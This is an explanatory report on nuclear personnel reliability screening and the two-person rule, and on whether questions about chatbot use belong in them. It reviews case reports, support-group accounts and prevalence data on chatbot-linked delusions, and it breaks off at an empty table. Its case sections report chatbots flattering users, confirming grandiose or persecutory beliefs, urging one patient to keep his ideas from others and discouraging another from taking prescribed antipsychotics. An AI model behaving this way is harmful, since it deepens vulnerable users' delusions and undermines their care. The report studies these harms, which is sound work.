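# Reliability screening for operators of dangerous systems who also use conversational AI

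## How reliability programs and the two-person rule work

A personnel reliability program is a system for deciding who may work with nuclear weapons or something comparably dangerous, and for removing people when others can no longer trust their judgment. Supervisors and doctors screen each candidate and keep monitoring them for as long as they hold the job. The U.S. military's program for nuclear weapons is called the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP). The officers who run it already consider a person's drinking, drug use and mental health.

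A newer question is whether reliability screening should also include questions about chatbots, which are conversational AI programs such as ChatGPT. Some heavy users have developed delusions, and people who operate dangerous systems presumably use chatbots much as everybody else does, at home if not at work. The answer depends largely on what screeners already catch under the existing rules.

Those rules appear in two Department of Defense documents, a manual titled *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015) and a shorter, higher-level instruction titled *DoD Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Assurance* (2016). Neither had a newer edition by the summer of 2026. The department had by then been renamed the Department of War, and its official index, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, still listed the 2015 manual that July, with a last amendment in May 2022. The department's *DoW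 Issuances* listed the 2016 instruction, last changed in 2019. The 2022 amendment only updated references and office names, so the substance of the manual is older than ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022.

### Who is in the program

The program applies to people based on their post rather than their rank. Commanders sort nuclear posts into two grades, critical and controlled, and must keep the number of posts as small as the mission allows. People in critical positions have access to a weapon and enough technical knowledge to tamper with it unnoticed, or can cause a launch, or control items such as launch codes. Missile crews and bomber pilots hold critical positions. Controlled positions involve access without that knowledge, as with crane operators, or guard duty, as with armed sentries. Clerks and cooks without access to weapons need no certification.

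At the end of 2016, 10,603 people held PRP certification, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017): 5,919 in the Air Force, 3,880 in the Navy, 693 in the Marine Corps and 111 in the Army. Another 36,464 Air Force security troops came under a separate program, Arming and Use of Force, which the Air Force rewrote in 2016 so that its guards would no longer also need PRP certification.

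The separate scheme also covers guards at bases with no nuclear weapons, so the combined total of 47,067 overstates how many people work near the weapons. The scheme still matters here because a new line about chatbots in the PRP manual would not apply to the Air Force's guards unless the Air Force added a similar one to its own rules.

### Getting certified

The 2016 instruction sets out nine essential elements. A person must:

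- be a US citizen
- hold a security clearance, with a fresh investigation every five years
- be fully qualified for the post
- have a certifying official verify their reliability before they start
- remain under continuous evaluation
- undergo a medical evaluation
- undergo a review of their personnel file
- sit a personal interview
- meet a set of criteria on character and competence

The criteria in the last item include mental alertness, emotional stability, sound judgment, allegiance to the United States and a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty.

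The certifying official, usually the unit's commander, decides whether to certify a person based on materials listed in the Department of Defense manual. These include a background investigation, normally completed within the past five years, that supports eligibility for a Top Secret clearance for a critical position or a Secret clearance for a controlled one. If the paperwork is late, the official can grant interim certification, which must be marked on the person's access badge or entry list where guards and supervisors can see it.

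A specially trained clinician, called the competent medical authority, alone decides which medical findings in a candidate's health record might bear on fitness, and passes those to the certifying official. The manual calls for both medical and psychological screening but prescribes no standard psychological test. When the records contain too little information to judge, the clinician evaluates the candidate, with a mental health consultation "when indicated."

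The official also reads the personnel file and interviews the candidate in person, in a meeting that must be separate from any routine welcome briefing. The official explains the standards and tells the candidate that they must report their own problems and that colleagues will report them too. A question about chatbots would fit naturally in this interview. Candidates must also show that they can learn the technical work. Drug testing is mandatory, and the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024), that service's version of the manual, adds a test every calendar year for certified military members.

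Under the manual, units may write procedures for carrying it out but may not add requirements of their own. A wing commander who wanted every candidate to disclose chatbot use would probably need the Pentagon to change the manual first, but a certifying official worried about one particular person could raise the subject without such a change.

### Watching, suspending, removing

After certification, members undergo what the manual calls continuing evaluation. The certifying official must frequently observe each member's behavior and performance, and consider conduct both on and off duty. Members agree to let officials and clinicians see certain records, including medical and mental health files, police records and credit reports. They must also report anything about themselves or a colleague in the program that might affect reliability. When a member has not been observed for a while, as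 often happens with reservists, the official must check on that period, perhaps with another interview, a drug test or a call to the civilian employer.

An official who has doubts about someone can suspend them, which takes them off PRP duties without starting to remove them from the program. A suspension lasts up to three months at first, and the official can extend it in three-month steps to a year. Decertification is more serious because it removes the person from the program. The official gives the person written reasons within 15 working days, and a more senior reviewing official examines the case. If the reviewing official agrees, the removal goes on the person's permanent record. Only the head of the service or agency can approve reinstatement. Under the 2016 instruction, decertification is not a punishment and may not be used as grounds for one.

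Officials now have more room for judgment than before. According to GAO, reviews in 2014 found the military's reliability programs too complex and heavy with paperwork. In response, the Pentagon cut the standards to the nine elements and dropped a requirement that commanders temporarily decertify people as soon as adverse information came in. Adding a new standing question would go against that trend.

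### Would the present rules catch a delusional operator?

A delusion is a false belief that a person keeps despite plain evidence against it, and that is not simply part of the person's culture or religion. Psychosis is a broader loss of touch with reality that can involve delusions, hallucinations (seeing or hearing things that are not there) or badly disordered thought and speech. A person can have a delusion without the other symptoms. In delusional disorder, a recognized psychiatric diagnosis, someone talks and works more or less normally on every subject but one, so a supervisor may have trouble noticing the disorder.

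A chatbot-linked delusion is one that arose or got worse while the person was using a chatbot, whether or not the chatbot caused it. One suspected contributor is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. "Heavy use" means frequent or long use, though researchers set different thresholds for it.

The criteria in the Department of Defense manual cover delusion and psychosis, though the manual names neither. A certifying official should weigh a mental health professional's opinion that someone has a condition that may indicate a defect in judgment, reliability or stability. Information suggesting that a person's current behavior shows such a defect also counts, even without a diagnosis, as does a pattern of emotionally unstable behavior or a failure to take prescribed medication. A person suspected of suicidal behavior is suspended until a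 mental health assessment is complete. If the official loses confidence in a person's reliability, decertification is mandatory. A certifying official who learned that an officer believed a chatbot was passing on secret orders could suspend that officer the same day, and decertification would follow once the reviewing official approved it.

The harder part is learning that someone has a delusion. A person with a delusion does not think of it as a problem to report. Colleagues can report only what they see, and conversations with a chatbot are private. The clinician sees only what is in the medical record, so someone must first have sought care. The manual does not list chat histories among the records open to review. The program has also missed disturbed people in earlier cases that did not involve a chatbot, notably at the Navy's submarine base at Bangor, Washington.

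Neither the manual nor the 2016 instruction mentions chatbots or AI. The closest provision is a suitability factor on misuse of information technology, which covers acts such as putting unauthorized software on systems that handle classified or sensitive information. It might apply to an officer who installed a chatbot on a work computer, but it would not apply to one who sat up every night talking to a chatbot on a personal phone. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), a newer policy on the safety and control of the weapons, includes assessments of "emerging and disruptive technology" as a threat to weapon systems, but relies on the older rules for the reliability of people.

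Those older rules treat habits in more than one way, and a chatbot rule could follow any of them. They require disqualification of anyone who has ever used a drug that could cause flashbacks, however well that person is now. They let the official weigh cannabis use from before the person joined. Drinking alone does not disqualify anyone; the official looks for a diagnosis, an incident, or habitual drinking to the point of impaired judgment. The alcohol rule seems the better model for chatbots, since so many people use them without harm. Under it, the official would look for use that had begun to do damage, instead of treating any use as the danger, as the flashback rule would.

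The program's statistics are unlikely to show whether such a question is needed. Each service reports its decertifications every year, sorted by reason, on a recommended form. A service would most likely record a chatbot-linked delusion under "emotional, mental, and personality disorder," and the form has no category for the chatbot link.

### What a screening question has to do

A question put to every member would be a screen, meaning a cheap test that picks out a few people for a closer look. Four terms describe how well a screen works. The base rate is how common the condition is in the group. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the screen flags. The false positive rate is the share of people without the condition whom it flags anyway. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who really have the condition, and it follows from the other three:

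positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (false positive rate × (1 − base rate))]

Suppose 1,000 people answer a screening question and 10 of them have the condition it screens for, a base rate of 1 percent. The question flags 8 of the 10, so its sensitivity is 80 percent. It also flags 99 of the other 990, a false positive rate of 10 percent. Of the 107 people flagged, 8 have the condition, so the positive predictive value is about 7.5 percent. When a condition is rare, even a fairly good screen flags mostly healthy people, and in a reliability program each of them may face a suspension or an awkward interview.

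### Reliability programs outside the military

The Department of Energy, whose contractors build and dismantle the weapons, runs its own Human Reliability Program under federal regulations (Part 712 of Title 10). It covers people who have access to large quantities of weapons-usable material or who work on nuclear explosives, and some others in sensitive posts. Members hold the department's Q clearance and take random drug and alcohol tests. Every year they have a supervisor's review, a medical assessment, a management evaluation and a security review. The medical assessment includes an interview about the person's psychological state, with a written psychological test at entry and every third year thereafter. A question about chatbots would fit easily into this interview. The PRP manual does not require a yearly interview of this kind.

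Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules require commercial nuclear plants to run fitness-for-duty programs, which include drug and alcohol testing and train staff to spot troubling behavior. The Federal Select Agent Program requires laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens, such as Ebola virus, to assess the suitability of staff before giving them access and to keep assessing it afterwards. Airline pilots need a medical certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration, whose standards make a history of psychosis disqualifying and, unlike the PRP manual, mention delusions by name.

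### The two-person rule

Screening will sometimes fail, so the most serious tasks require more than one person. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014), "at least two authorized persons must be present" whenever anyone handles or works on a nuclear weapon or certain components, unless a specific safety rule allows an exception. Each of the two must be able to detect a wrong or unauthorized step in the task and must understand its safety and security requirements.

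The two-person rule was meant to ensure that "a lone individual cannot perform an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure" on a weapon, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013). That instruction required commanders to mark out "no-lone zones" and both members of a team to hold PRP certification. Crews could break the rule in an emergency that immediately threatened people's safety or a weapon's security, but a war exercise did not count as an emergency. *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) has since replaced the instruction.

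The two safeguards depend on each other. Screening is supposed to supply two people of sound judgment, and each is supposed to catch what screening missed in the other. This can fail if the same thing has gone wrong with both people. Engineers call the failure of two safeguards through one shared influence a common-cause failure, and some of the pairing rules already guard against something like it. Under the PRP manual, two people with interim certification may not form a team together, because neither has a completed background check for the post. The Department of Defense's 2024 policy goes further for people with access to Sigma 14, a class of secrets about ways to cause an unauthorized nuclear detonation. They may not serve on any two-person team that could reach a weapon.

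Two operators who rely on the same chatbot could share a different kind of weakness. If both ask it about a doubtful step in a procedure and get the same wrong answer, each may take the other's agreement as confirmation. Neither of those pairing restrictions would prevent them from being paired.

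## What case reports of chatbot-linked delusions show

In 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested that chatbots might bring on delusions in people prone to psychosis. News stories about such delusions multiplied in 2025, and psychiatrists' case reports started to appear at the end of that year. A case report is a clinician's account of one patient, drawn from examinations, medical notes and sometimes the patient's chat logs. There are only a handful about chatbots so far, but they show how particular people went from ordinary use to a delusion and who noticed it.

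### Four patients

The patients differ in how much their medical records would have revealed beforehand. Caldwell and Ho (2025), in *Machine Madness*, described a 41-year-old freelancer with a history of psychosis brought on by cannabis and anabolic steroids. He was using cannabis and testosterone again, and was working longer and longer hours with AI tools on what he called "quantum research." He came to believe that unseen forces were targeting him because of this work, and he called the police from a hotel. His father had noticed that he hardly slept and yelled about AI. The man refused admission and left the emergency department the next day. *Machine Madness* does not report how many hours he worked or whether he recovered. A reliability program would probably have excluded him for the earlier psychosis, or caught the cannabis in a drug test, without any questions about chatbots.

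*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman who worked in medicine and already knew how the language models behind chatbots operate. She had no history of psychosis or mania (a period of abnormally high energy and mood), but she had been diagnosed with depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, and took an antidepressant and a stimulant. After losing about 36 hours of sleep while on call, she started using ChatGPT, partly for everyday questions and partly to find out whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself.

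She stayed up another night pressing ChatGPT for an answer. Its replies included a warning that it could never replace her brother, but they also listed traces he had left online and described "digital resurrection tools" as something that would soon be real. One reply read, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and talking fast, convinced that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could speak to her brother. The delusions cleared with an antipsychotic drug, and she went home after a week.

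Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped that drug and restarted the stimulant, and she resumed long conversations with ChatGPT. Three months later, after losing sleep because of air travel, she became delusional again and spent three more days in hospital. A PRP clinician would have seen her diagnoses and prescriptions, though these might not have disqualified her. Pierre and colleagues do not say what people at her work noticed.

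*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric record and no known family history of mental illness. He took a large amount of psilocybin mushrooms at a recreational event, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. Over the next week he slept about five hours in six nights and had long, emotional conversations with ChatGPT. He had used AI at home and at work for years and had come to trust it. He believed he had undergone a spiritual awakening and that his brain had been perfected and deserved study.

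The transcript contains some sensible advice, such as not to leave his job without a plan, but much more encouragement. Some replies discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic that the emergency department had prescribed. His partner and a friend had taken him there after about a week of strange behavior, and doctors detained him. He spent two weeks on a psychiatric ward and later six weeks in a private unit, and he recovered. Shah and Morrin think the drugs were the more likely cause and cannot tell whether ChatGPT contributed at all.

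The most troubling case for a screener is a Danish student in his twenties who had no personal or family psychiatric history and did not use drugs. He was under strain, with illness in the family, an injured foot and a master's thesis to finish. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Munkholm and Østergaard, 2026) reports that he had used ChatGPT only for mundane tasks until he uploaded about 200 pages of his diary and asked for a psychological assessment. The answer impressed him, and he began to use ChatGPT intensely.

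Over about four weeks (the case report's abstract gives eight), he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement. He thought he had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT's replies consistently supported these ideas and urged him to keep them from people who did not understand him. He contacted several politicians. His behavior grew erratic, his family intervened, and he voluntarily entered a psychiatric ward three months after the diary upload.

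Doctors there recorded that he was talkative, overactive and irritable, but he did not seem to need less sleep and had mostly kept up his daily routine. They did not realize what part ChatGPT had played, and he kept using it on the ward. He later said he had still been psychotic when they discharged him, and had known what to do and say to get out. Someone who could do that could presumably also pass an interview with a certifying official. He never took the antipsychotic they prescribed for him to take at home. Even so, outpatient staff found no delusions three weeks later, and after seven months he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

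Munkholm, who had treated him, read the full chat log months after the discharge. The extent of his grandiose beliefs became clear only then, which settled the diagnosis as a manic episode with psychotic symptoms. The patient believes that ChatGPT helped cause his illness. Munkholm and Østergaard agree, but accept that nobody can know what would have happened without it. First manic episodes commonly begin at about his age, so the timing may be a coincidence.

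### Collections of cases

The Human Line Project, a Canadian support group for people harmed by chatbots, is a broader but shallower source. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 185 accounts that people had sent in through the group's website between August 2025 and February 2026. Users wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote the rest. Pairs of clinical raters judged whether each account described a delusion. They found delusions in 102 accounts, or 55 percent. The two raters agreed on 71 percent of accounts, and a third person decided the others.

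The most common theme in those 102 accounts was a belief that the AI was conscious, which appeared in 47. Religious ideas, mystical ideas about technology and supposed scientific discoveries each appeared in 16 to 18. Grandiose beliefs, in which people think they have special powers or importance, outnumbered persecutory ones by 58 to 35. In about half of the accounts, the chatbot reportedly confirmed the belief.

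Morrin and other colleagues had earlier reviewed cases from the press in *The Lancet Psychiatry* (March 2026) and found similar themes. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) summarizes them as a spiritual awakening or hidden truth, a sentient or godlike AI, and a romance that the user thinks the AI returns. Most of the stories start with harmless everyday use and drift gradually. Morrin told Scientific American, in *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, that the people in these cases had clear delusions but no hallucinations or disordered thought. Coworkers would have more trouble spotting somebody like that than the agitated, fast-talking patients in the hospital reports. Hospitals mainly see people whose behavior has already alarmed somebody.

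The harms in the 185 accounts included 39 hospital admissions, 31 lost jobs, nine arrests and four suicides. Five accounts described harm to other people. Only eight mentioned recovery, while 30 described ongoing symptoms.

Morrin and colleagues found a previous psychiatric diagnosis in 32 percent of all the accounts, but the form for relatives and friends did not ask about one. Among users writing about themselves, the share was 55 percent, and 8 percent had a previous diagnosis of a psychotic disorder. The other 45 percent had no diagnosis or did not mention one, and some of them also had no delusion. According to HSToday's *AI-Induced Psychosis Raises New Questions for National Security*, most, but not all, of the reported cases considered in a RAND report on the security implications involved earlier mental health conditions.

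### What a screener or a colleague could have seen

Reliability programs already look for a psychiatric history, so they are most likely to miss people who do not have one yet. Two of the four patients had no such history. They may not be unusual, since 61 percent of the "AI psychosis" cases at one large medical center involved a first episode of psychosis (Dolan, 2026, *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real*).

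Onset was often fast. The woman who worked in medicine seems to have been in hospital within days of first use, and the man who had taken psilocybin was in an emergency department after a week. The Danish student's delusions developed over a month or two.

Cases reported in the press developed over similar periods. Allan Brooks told Michigan Public (2026) that he came to believe mathematics he had worked out with ChatGPT could break encryption. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler analyzed more than a million words of Brooks's chats and put the episode's length at nearly a month. A technology worker who gave only his middle name, James, told CNN's Hadas Gold that his conversations with ChatGPT changed in May and that by June he was trying to free a "digital God." He took a low dose of an antidepressant but said he had no history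 of psychosis.

The 185 accounts give little evidence of how quickly the delusions developed, because Morrin and colleagues did not measure this. Among the 64 people who reported how long they had used a chatbot, the median was 12 months, but that figure covers all of their chatbot use.

Even the yearly psychological interview in the Department of Energy's program could miss delusions that develop this quickly. Any of these people could have answered honestly, passed, and become delusional within two months. Colleagues who see them every day could notice sooner, but only if there are visible signs.

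None of these studies measured whether people kept functioning at work. The freelancer was working more hours than ever, which a supervisor could easily mistake for dedication. The Danish student mostly kept up his routine while he believed he was defending Europe. But 31 of the 185 accounts (17 percent) involved a lost job. The published figures do not show whether those people lost their jobs because of mistakes, absence or something they said, or how long they had been unwell by then.

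Users reported rather different things from the people around them. The shares below are from Morrin and colleagues and cover all 185 accounts, including those without a delusion.

| Sign or outcome | Users' own accounts (95) | Accounts by relatives and others (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 31% | 84% |
| Loss of insight (not recognizing that something is wrong) | 22% | 60% |
| Relationship breakdown | 19% | 48% |
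| Belief that the AI is conscious | 17% | 46% |
| Use for most waking hours, or repeated sessions of eight hours or more or overnight | 15% | 31% |
| Job loss | 14% | 20% |
| Lost sleep | 19% | 12% |

Part of the gap exists because the form for relatives included direct questions about whether the person had withdrawn from others and whether they had described the AI as conscious or alive, but none about sleep. The 12 percent is therefore only the share who mentioned sleep unprompted. Sleep loss was prominent in three of the four patients in the clinical cases. It is also common among people who work nights and long shifts, as many operators do, and most of them are not becoming delusional.

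The PRP relies on self-reporting, which is a problem when people don't recognize their own delusions. Brooks described his project as "a top secret mission between me and the bot."

Colleagues rarely appear in this evidence. The people who noticed a problem were the freelancer's father, the Danish student's family, and the partner and friend of the man who took psilocybin. Relatives, in-laws, partners and former partners wrote 73 of the 90 second-hand accounts to the Human Line Project, friends wrote eight, and others wrote nine. Colleagues may have seen nothing, or they may be less likely to contact a support group. Either way, the early signs people reported were mostly visible at home: nights spent with the chatbot, withdrawal from the family, and talk of a discovery or a mission. At work the same person might seem tired, irritable and unusually talkative, or might keep bringing up AI.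 The PRP does not require families to report the signs they see at home.

### No known case among operators

No public report appears to describe a chatbot-linked delusion in someone known to hold a security clearance, serve in the armed forces, fly aircraft or work with nuclear weapons or reactors. Articles written for a security audience use cases from outside these groups. HSToday's *AI-Induced Psychosis*, by the physician Matthew Turner, discusses a 19-year-old who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021, and a Connecticut man with a history of alcoholism and suicidality who killed his mother and himself in 2025. Turner also considers a hypothetical adversary who induces delusions in an intelligence officer. ClearanceJobs, a site for people with security clearances, has warned that veterans may come to depend on chatbots, partly because those who held clearances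 struggle to find people they are comfortable confiding in.

The published cases closest to operators of dangerous systems involve people in skilled jobs with some technical responsibility. They include the woman who had been on call; James; and Chad Nicholls, a 49-year-old software engineer whose story appeared in Futurism's *Reality Check*. As far as the reports show, none of them had gone through anything like PRP screening.

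The absence of a known case is only mildly reassuring. The PRP is tiny compared with the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT, so it could have the same rate of delusions as the public and still have very few cases. A case also might not become public, because medical files are private and the program's statistics would not show the link to a chatbot. According to HSToday's summary, RAND judged that effects on key national security roles are unlikely in the near term.

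### What case reports cannot show

Case reports cannot show how likely a heavy chatbot user is to become ill, because they include some of the people who did and leave out everyone who used a chatbot just as much and stayed well. Morrin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own data, which came from people who had sought out a place to report harm.

Publicity also affects which cases come to light. The Danish student contacted a journalist after reading a newspaper article about American cases, and his psychiatrist read the chat log as a result. Nicholls recognized his own experience while watching a television segment about Brooks. Other cases surface through the courts. Ars Technica's *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus* (2026) reported that Michael Lines sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that weeks of exchanges with ChatGPT led him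 to believe he was Jesus and then to attempt suicide. Chat logs in a lawsuit can be valuable evidence, but a plaintiff has little reason to emphasize other causes. An expert interviewed in the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) warned that press accounts may leave out medical context, such as a family history of schizophrenia.

In most of the 86 accounts that gave a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. OpenAI admitted that April that an update had made GPT-4o too sycophantic. This may have contributed, but more people were also using chatbots by then. The woman who worked in medicine found the next model, GPT-5, "much harder to manipulate," but still became delusional again. Operators today use newer models, and these cases cannot show whether the risk has gone up or down.

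The most difficult problem is reverse causation, where a developing illness drives the heavy chatbot use. Someone becoming manic sleeps less, talks more and takes up grand projects, and a chatbot is available all night. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who already believed that online media contained coded messages about a mission. He began spending most evenings alone with a chatbot only in the weeks after doctors diagnosed psychosis and started treatment. A colleague who met him at that stage might well have blamed the chatbot. Pierre and colleagues acknowledge that something similar may have happened with their patient, whose second set of delusions arose largely without encouragement from ChatGPT.

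Chat logs can help show whether intense chatbot use or illness came first. In the Danish case, the intense use began before any sign of illness that the doctors could identify, which is the main reason to take that case seriously. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, and Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. That should establish the order in more cases, but it would still leave out healthy heavy users.

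If heavy chatbot use is only an early symptom of delusions, banning operators from using chatbots would not prevent the delusions, but a sudden change in an operator's use could still be worth asking about in screening.

### The argument over the name

Journalists usually call these cases "AI psychosis." It is not a recognized diagnosis, and psychiatrists disagree about whether it should be one. The phrase is inaccurate for most of the reported patients, who have delusions without the other symptoms of psychosis, and some researchers prefer "AI-associated delusions." It also implies that AI caused the illness, which nobody has established. Au Yeung and colleagues add that doctors can already record chatbot use as a trigger under existing diagnoses, and that a new label based on anecdotes could bring stigma and distract from other harms. The expert in the Harvard Gazette complained that people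 now apply the label to any case involving AI, which makes the genuine ones harder to find. Delusions have long incorporated the technology of their day. Pierre and colleagues accept that some of the recent alarm could be a moral panic.

They reply that a television or radio in an older delusion was passive, whereas their patient's chat logs show that ChatGPT helped form the belief. Au Yeung and colleagues compare this to *folie à deux*, a rare condition in which one person takes on another's delusion. They argue that a recognized name would prompt doctors to ask about chatbots, give researchers common criteria for counting cases and put pressure on AI companies. The Danish case supports the need to ask, since the patient's doctors missed ChatGPT's role for months. But doctors can ask without a new diagnosis, and Au Yeung and colleagues recommend taking a "technological history" whether or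 not the label lasts.

A certifying official does not have to settle this, since the PRP criteria do not require a diagnosis. But the choice of words could affect what people tell officials. A missile officer who has been losing sleep over a chatbot may be willing to mention the lost sleep, but less so if it is likely to put "AI psychosis" in their file.

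## How common chatbot-linked delusions are in medical records, company data and surveys

Unlike case reports, medical records and company data cover a known number of patients or users, so researchers can use them to estimate a rate. The figures so far suggest that chatbot-linked delusions are rare, though each figure misses many cases or includes many doubtful ones. None comes from a workforce that had already passed a reliability screen.

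### The Vanderbilt study

Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville searched the center's records after noticing a rise in patients with delusions about AI. Zachary Bergson and colleagues published the results in *JAMA Psychiatry* in October 2026. According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), 215,712 people received mental health care at the center between December 2022 and April 2026. The researchers classified 28 of them, or about one in 7,700 (0.013 percent), as having "AI psychosis," which they defined as psychosis linked to chatbot use.

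The researchers started with 578,058 records, according to Lee (2026), in *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가*, a Korean article on the study. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, an earlier version of the paper, describes the method. They searched for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "AI," then discarded records that were not about AI and patients whose primary diagnosis did not include psychosis. This left 73 patients. Three raters read the notes and sorted the patients into groups.

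| Group | Patients | Share in a first episode of psychosis |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis linked to chatbot use | 28 | 61% |
| Delusions about AI, but no record of chatbot use | 28 | 29% |
| Chatbot use with no apparent effect on the illness | 17 | 18% |

The raters also judged the chatbot's role in the 28 linked cases. In 18 (64 percent), they classed it as an "amplifier," which made existing symptoms worse. In six it was the "object" of the delusion, and in three it was a "catalyst" that brought on new symptoms. The remaining patient presumably fell into the fourth category, "co-author."

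A patient can have existing symptoms without a known illness. Of the 28 patients, 17 were in a first episode and 18 had symptoms that the chatbot amplified, so at least seven were in both groups. They were already becoming ill when the chatbot made their symptoms worse, but had no earlier psychotic episode for a screener to find. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages are "hungry for answers" about the strange things they have started to experience, which makes them vulnerable to a chatbot that offers explanations.

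The high share of first episodes may reflect what gets into the notes, since doctors probably ask a new patient more about chatbot use than one they have treated for ten years. But that should also have raised the share among the 17 patients whose chatbot use seemed harmless, and only three of them were in a first episode. The groups are small, and Psychiatric News points out that the study covered a single medical center and used a rating system that nobody has clinically validated.

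Of the 28 patients, 24 came in after OpenAI released GPT-4o, the model known for its sycophancy, in May 2024. About 23 of the study's 40 months fell after the release, so if cases had been spread evenly, about 16 patients would have come in during that time. The excess is consistent with GPT-4o being worse than its predecessors, but also with growing chatbot use or with doctors starting to record "AI psychosis" after reading about it.

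### Why record searches undercount

A search of medical records finds only what clinicians recorded. Lee notes that a record won't mention chatbots if nobody asked about them and the patient did not bring them up. Some patients mention that they use a chatbot but not what they told it, according to *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models. A doctor might then record the use as harmless or, as with the Danish student, miss how much it mattered.

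A second Danish study of records gives some idea of how much goes unrecorded. Østergaard's team searched the notes of the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region, which serve about 1.4 million residents. According to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*, the notes covered nearly 54,000 patients treated between September 2022 and June 2025, and the team looked for "chatbot," "ChatGPT" and 20 common misspellings. Of more than ten million notes, 181 mentioned a chatbot, and these concerned 126 patients.

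That is about one patient in 430. In an October 2025 survey of British adults, cited by Shah and Morrin, more than a third had used a chatbot for mental health support. The survey covered a different country, and the Danish records begin before ChatGPT existed, but the true share of Danish patients who used chatbots must still have been far higher than one in 430. The notes left out nearly all of this use. Most of it was probably harmless, and doctors are more likely to write down use that alarms them, so the undercount of harmful cases should be smaller, though nobody knows by how much.

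Records also miss people who never seek care or who seek it elsewhere. At Vanderbilt, some of the 28 patients with delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use may have been using one. If all 28 were, and the chatbot had contributed to the delusions in each case, the total would double to 56, or 0.026 percent.

The Vanderbilt raters could also have counted too many cases. They worked from notes, and a note that a patient "talks to ChatGPT all night" may describe a symptom of the illness rather than something that made it worse.

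### What other clinicians have seen

The Danish researchers judged that chatbot use seemed to have harmed 38 of their 126 patients. Aarhus University's *New research* lists delusions, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders as the most common problems. Delusions got worse in 11 patients, or 0.02 percent of everyone treated, which is close to the Vanderbilt figure. The two rates are not strictly comparable because the Danish count includes only people in specialist psychiatric services and ended ten months earlier. NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns* (2026) reports that notes of this kind became more frequent over the study period. Østergaard expects more cases to come to light.

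Clinicians' accounts differ widely. John Torous, a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, told the Harvard Gazette that he had expected a wave of patients after reading the news, but it never came. *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*, a Becker's Behavioral Health summary of New York Times interviews, reports that a Vanderbilt psychologist described seven patients in one year whose delusions had escalated after long conversations with AI. Those seven may be among the 28 in the Vanderbilt study. If they are, one clinician saw a quarter of the cases found at a large medical center in more than three years, which suggests either that such patients are concentrated in a few specialist clinics or that other clinicians did not ask about AI use.

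How often clinicians see these cases depends heavily on where they work. A forensic psychiatrist in Sacramento told the Times that chatbots had intensified the delusions of two of the roughly 30 people she evaluated in a year for violent felony charges. That is about 7 percent, some 500 times the Vanderbilt rate, but the group is tiny and serious mental illness is common in it.

### What the companies have counted

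OpenAI can look for signs of illness in conversations, including those of people who never see a doctor. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimates that around 0.07 percent of ChatGPT users active in a given week show "possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania," and that about 0.01 percent of messages contain such signs. Shah and Morrin put the number of such users at 560,000 a week.

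OpenAI counted users who showed possible signs of illness, whatever the cause, so that number is not a count of people whom ChatGPT has made psychotic. Someone who has had schizophrenia for 20 years and writes to ChatGPT about hearing voices would be included, even if the replies did no harm. Schizophrenia alone affects more than 0.07 percent of adults, so the figure would not be surprising even if ChatGPT had no effect on anybody's mental health.

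Many of the people flagged may be well. OpenAI explains in a footnote that it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases, which is a common problem when screening for something rare. It also warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. The system will also miss some people who are ill. For example, a user who calmly describes a single delusion about a mathematical discovery might not look like an emergency.

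OpenAI's weekly estimate does not show how often the same people reappear, so it cannot be converted into a yearly one. The yearly share could be anywhere between 0.07 percent, if the same users showed signs every week, and about 3.6 percent, if they were different people each week.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has since used an automated tool called Clio to measure something slightly different in almost 1.5 million Claude conversations, according to Futurism's *Psychosis Epidemic*. The tool flagged potential for what Anthropic's researchers called "reality distortion," in which the AI twists the user's sense of what is real, in about one conversation in 1,300. It flagged potential for "action distortion," in which the AI pushes the user into doing something, in about one in 6,000. Futurism wrote that the conversations "led to" distortion, but nobody checked what happened to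 the users. The figures also count conversations instead of people, and one person with a delusion may have dozens of conversations.

### Why these figures cannot be combined

| Source of data | Group covered | What researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
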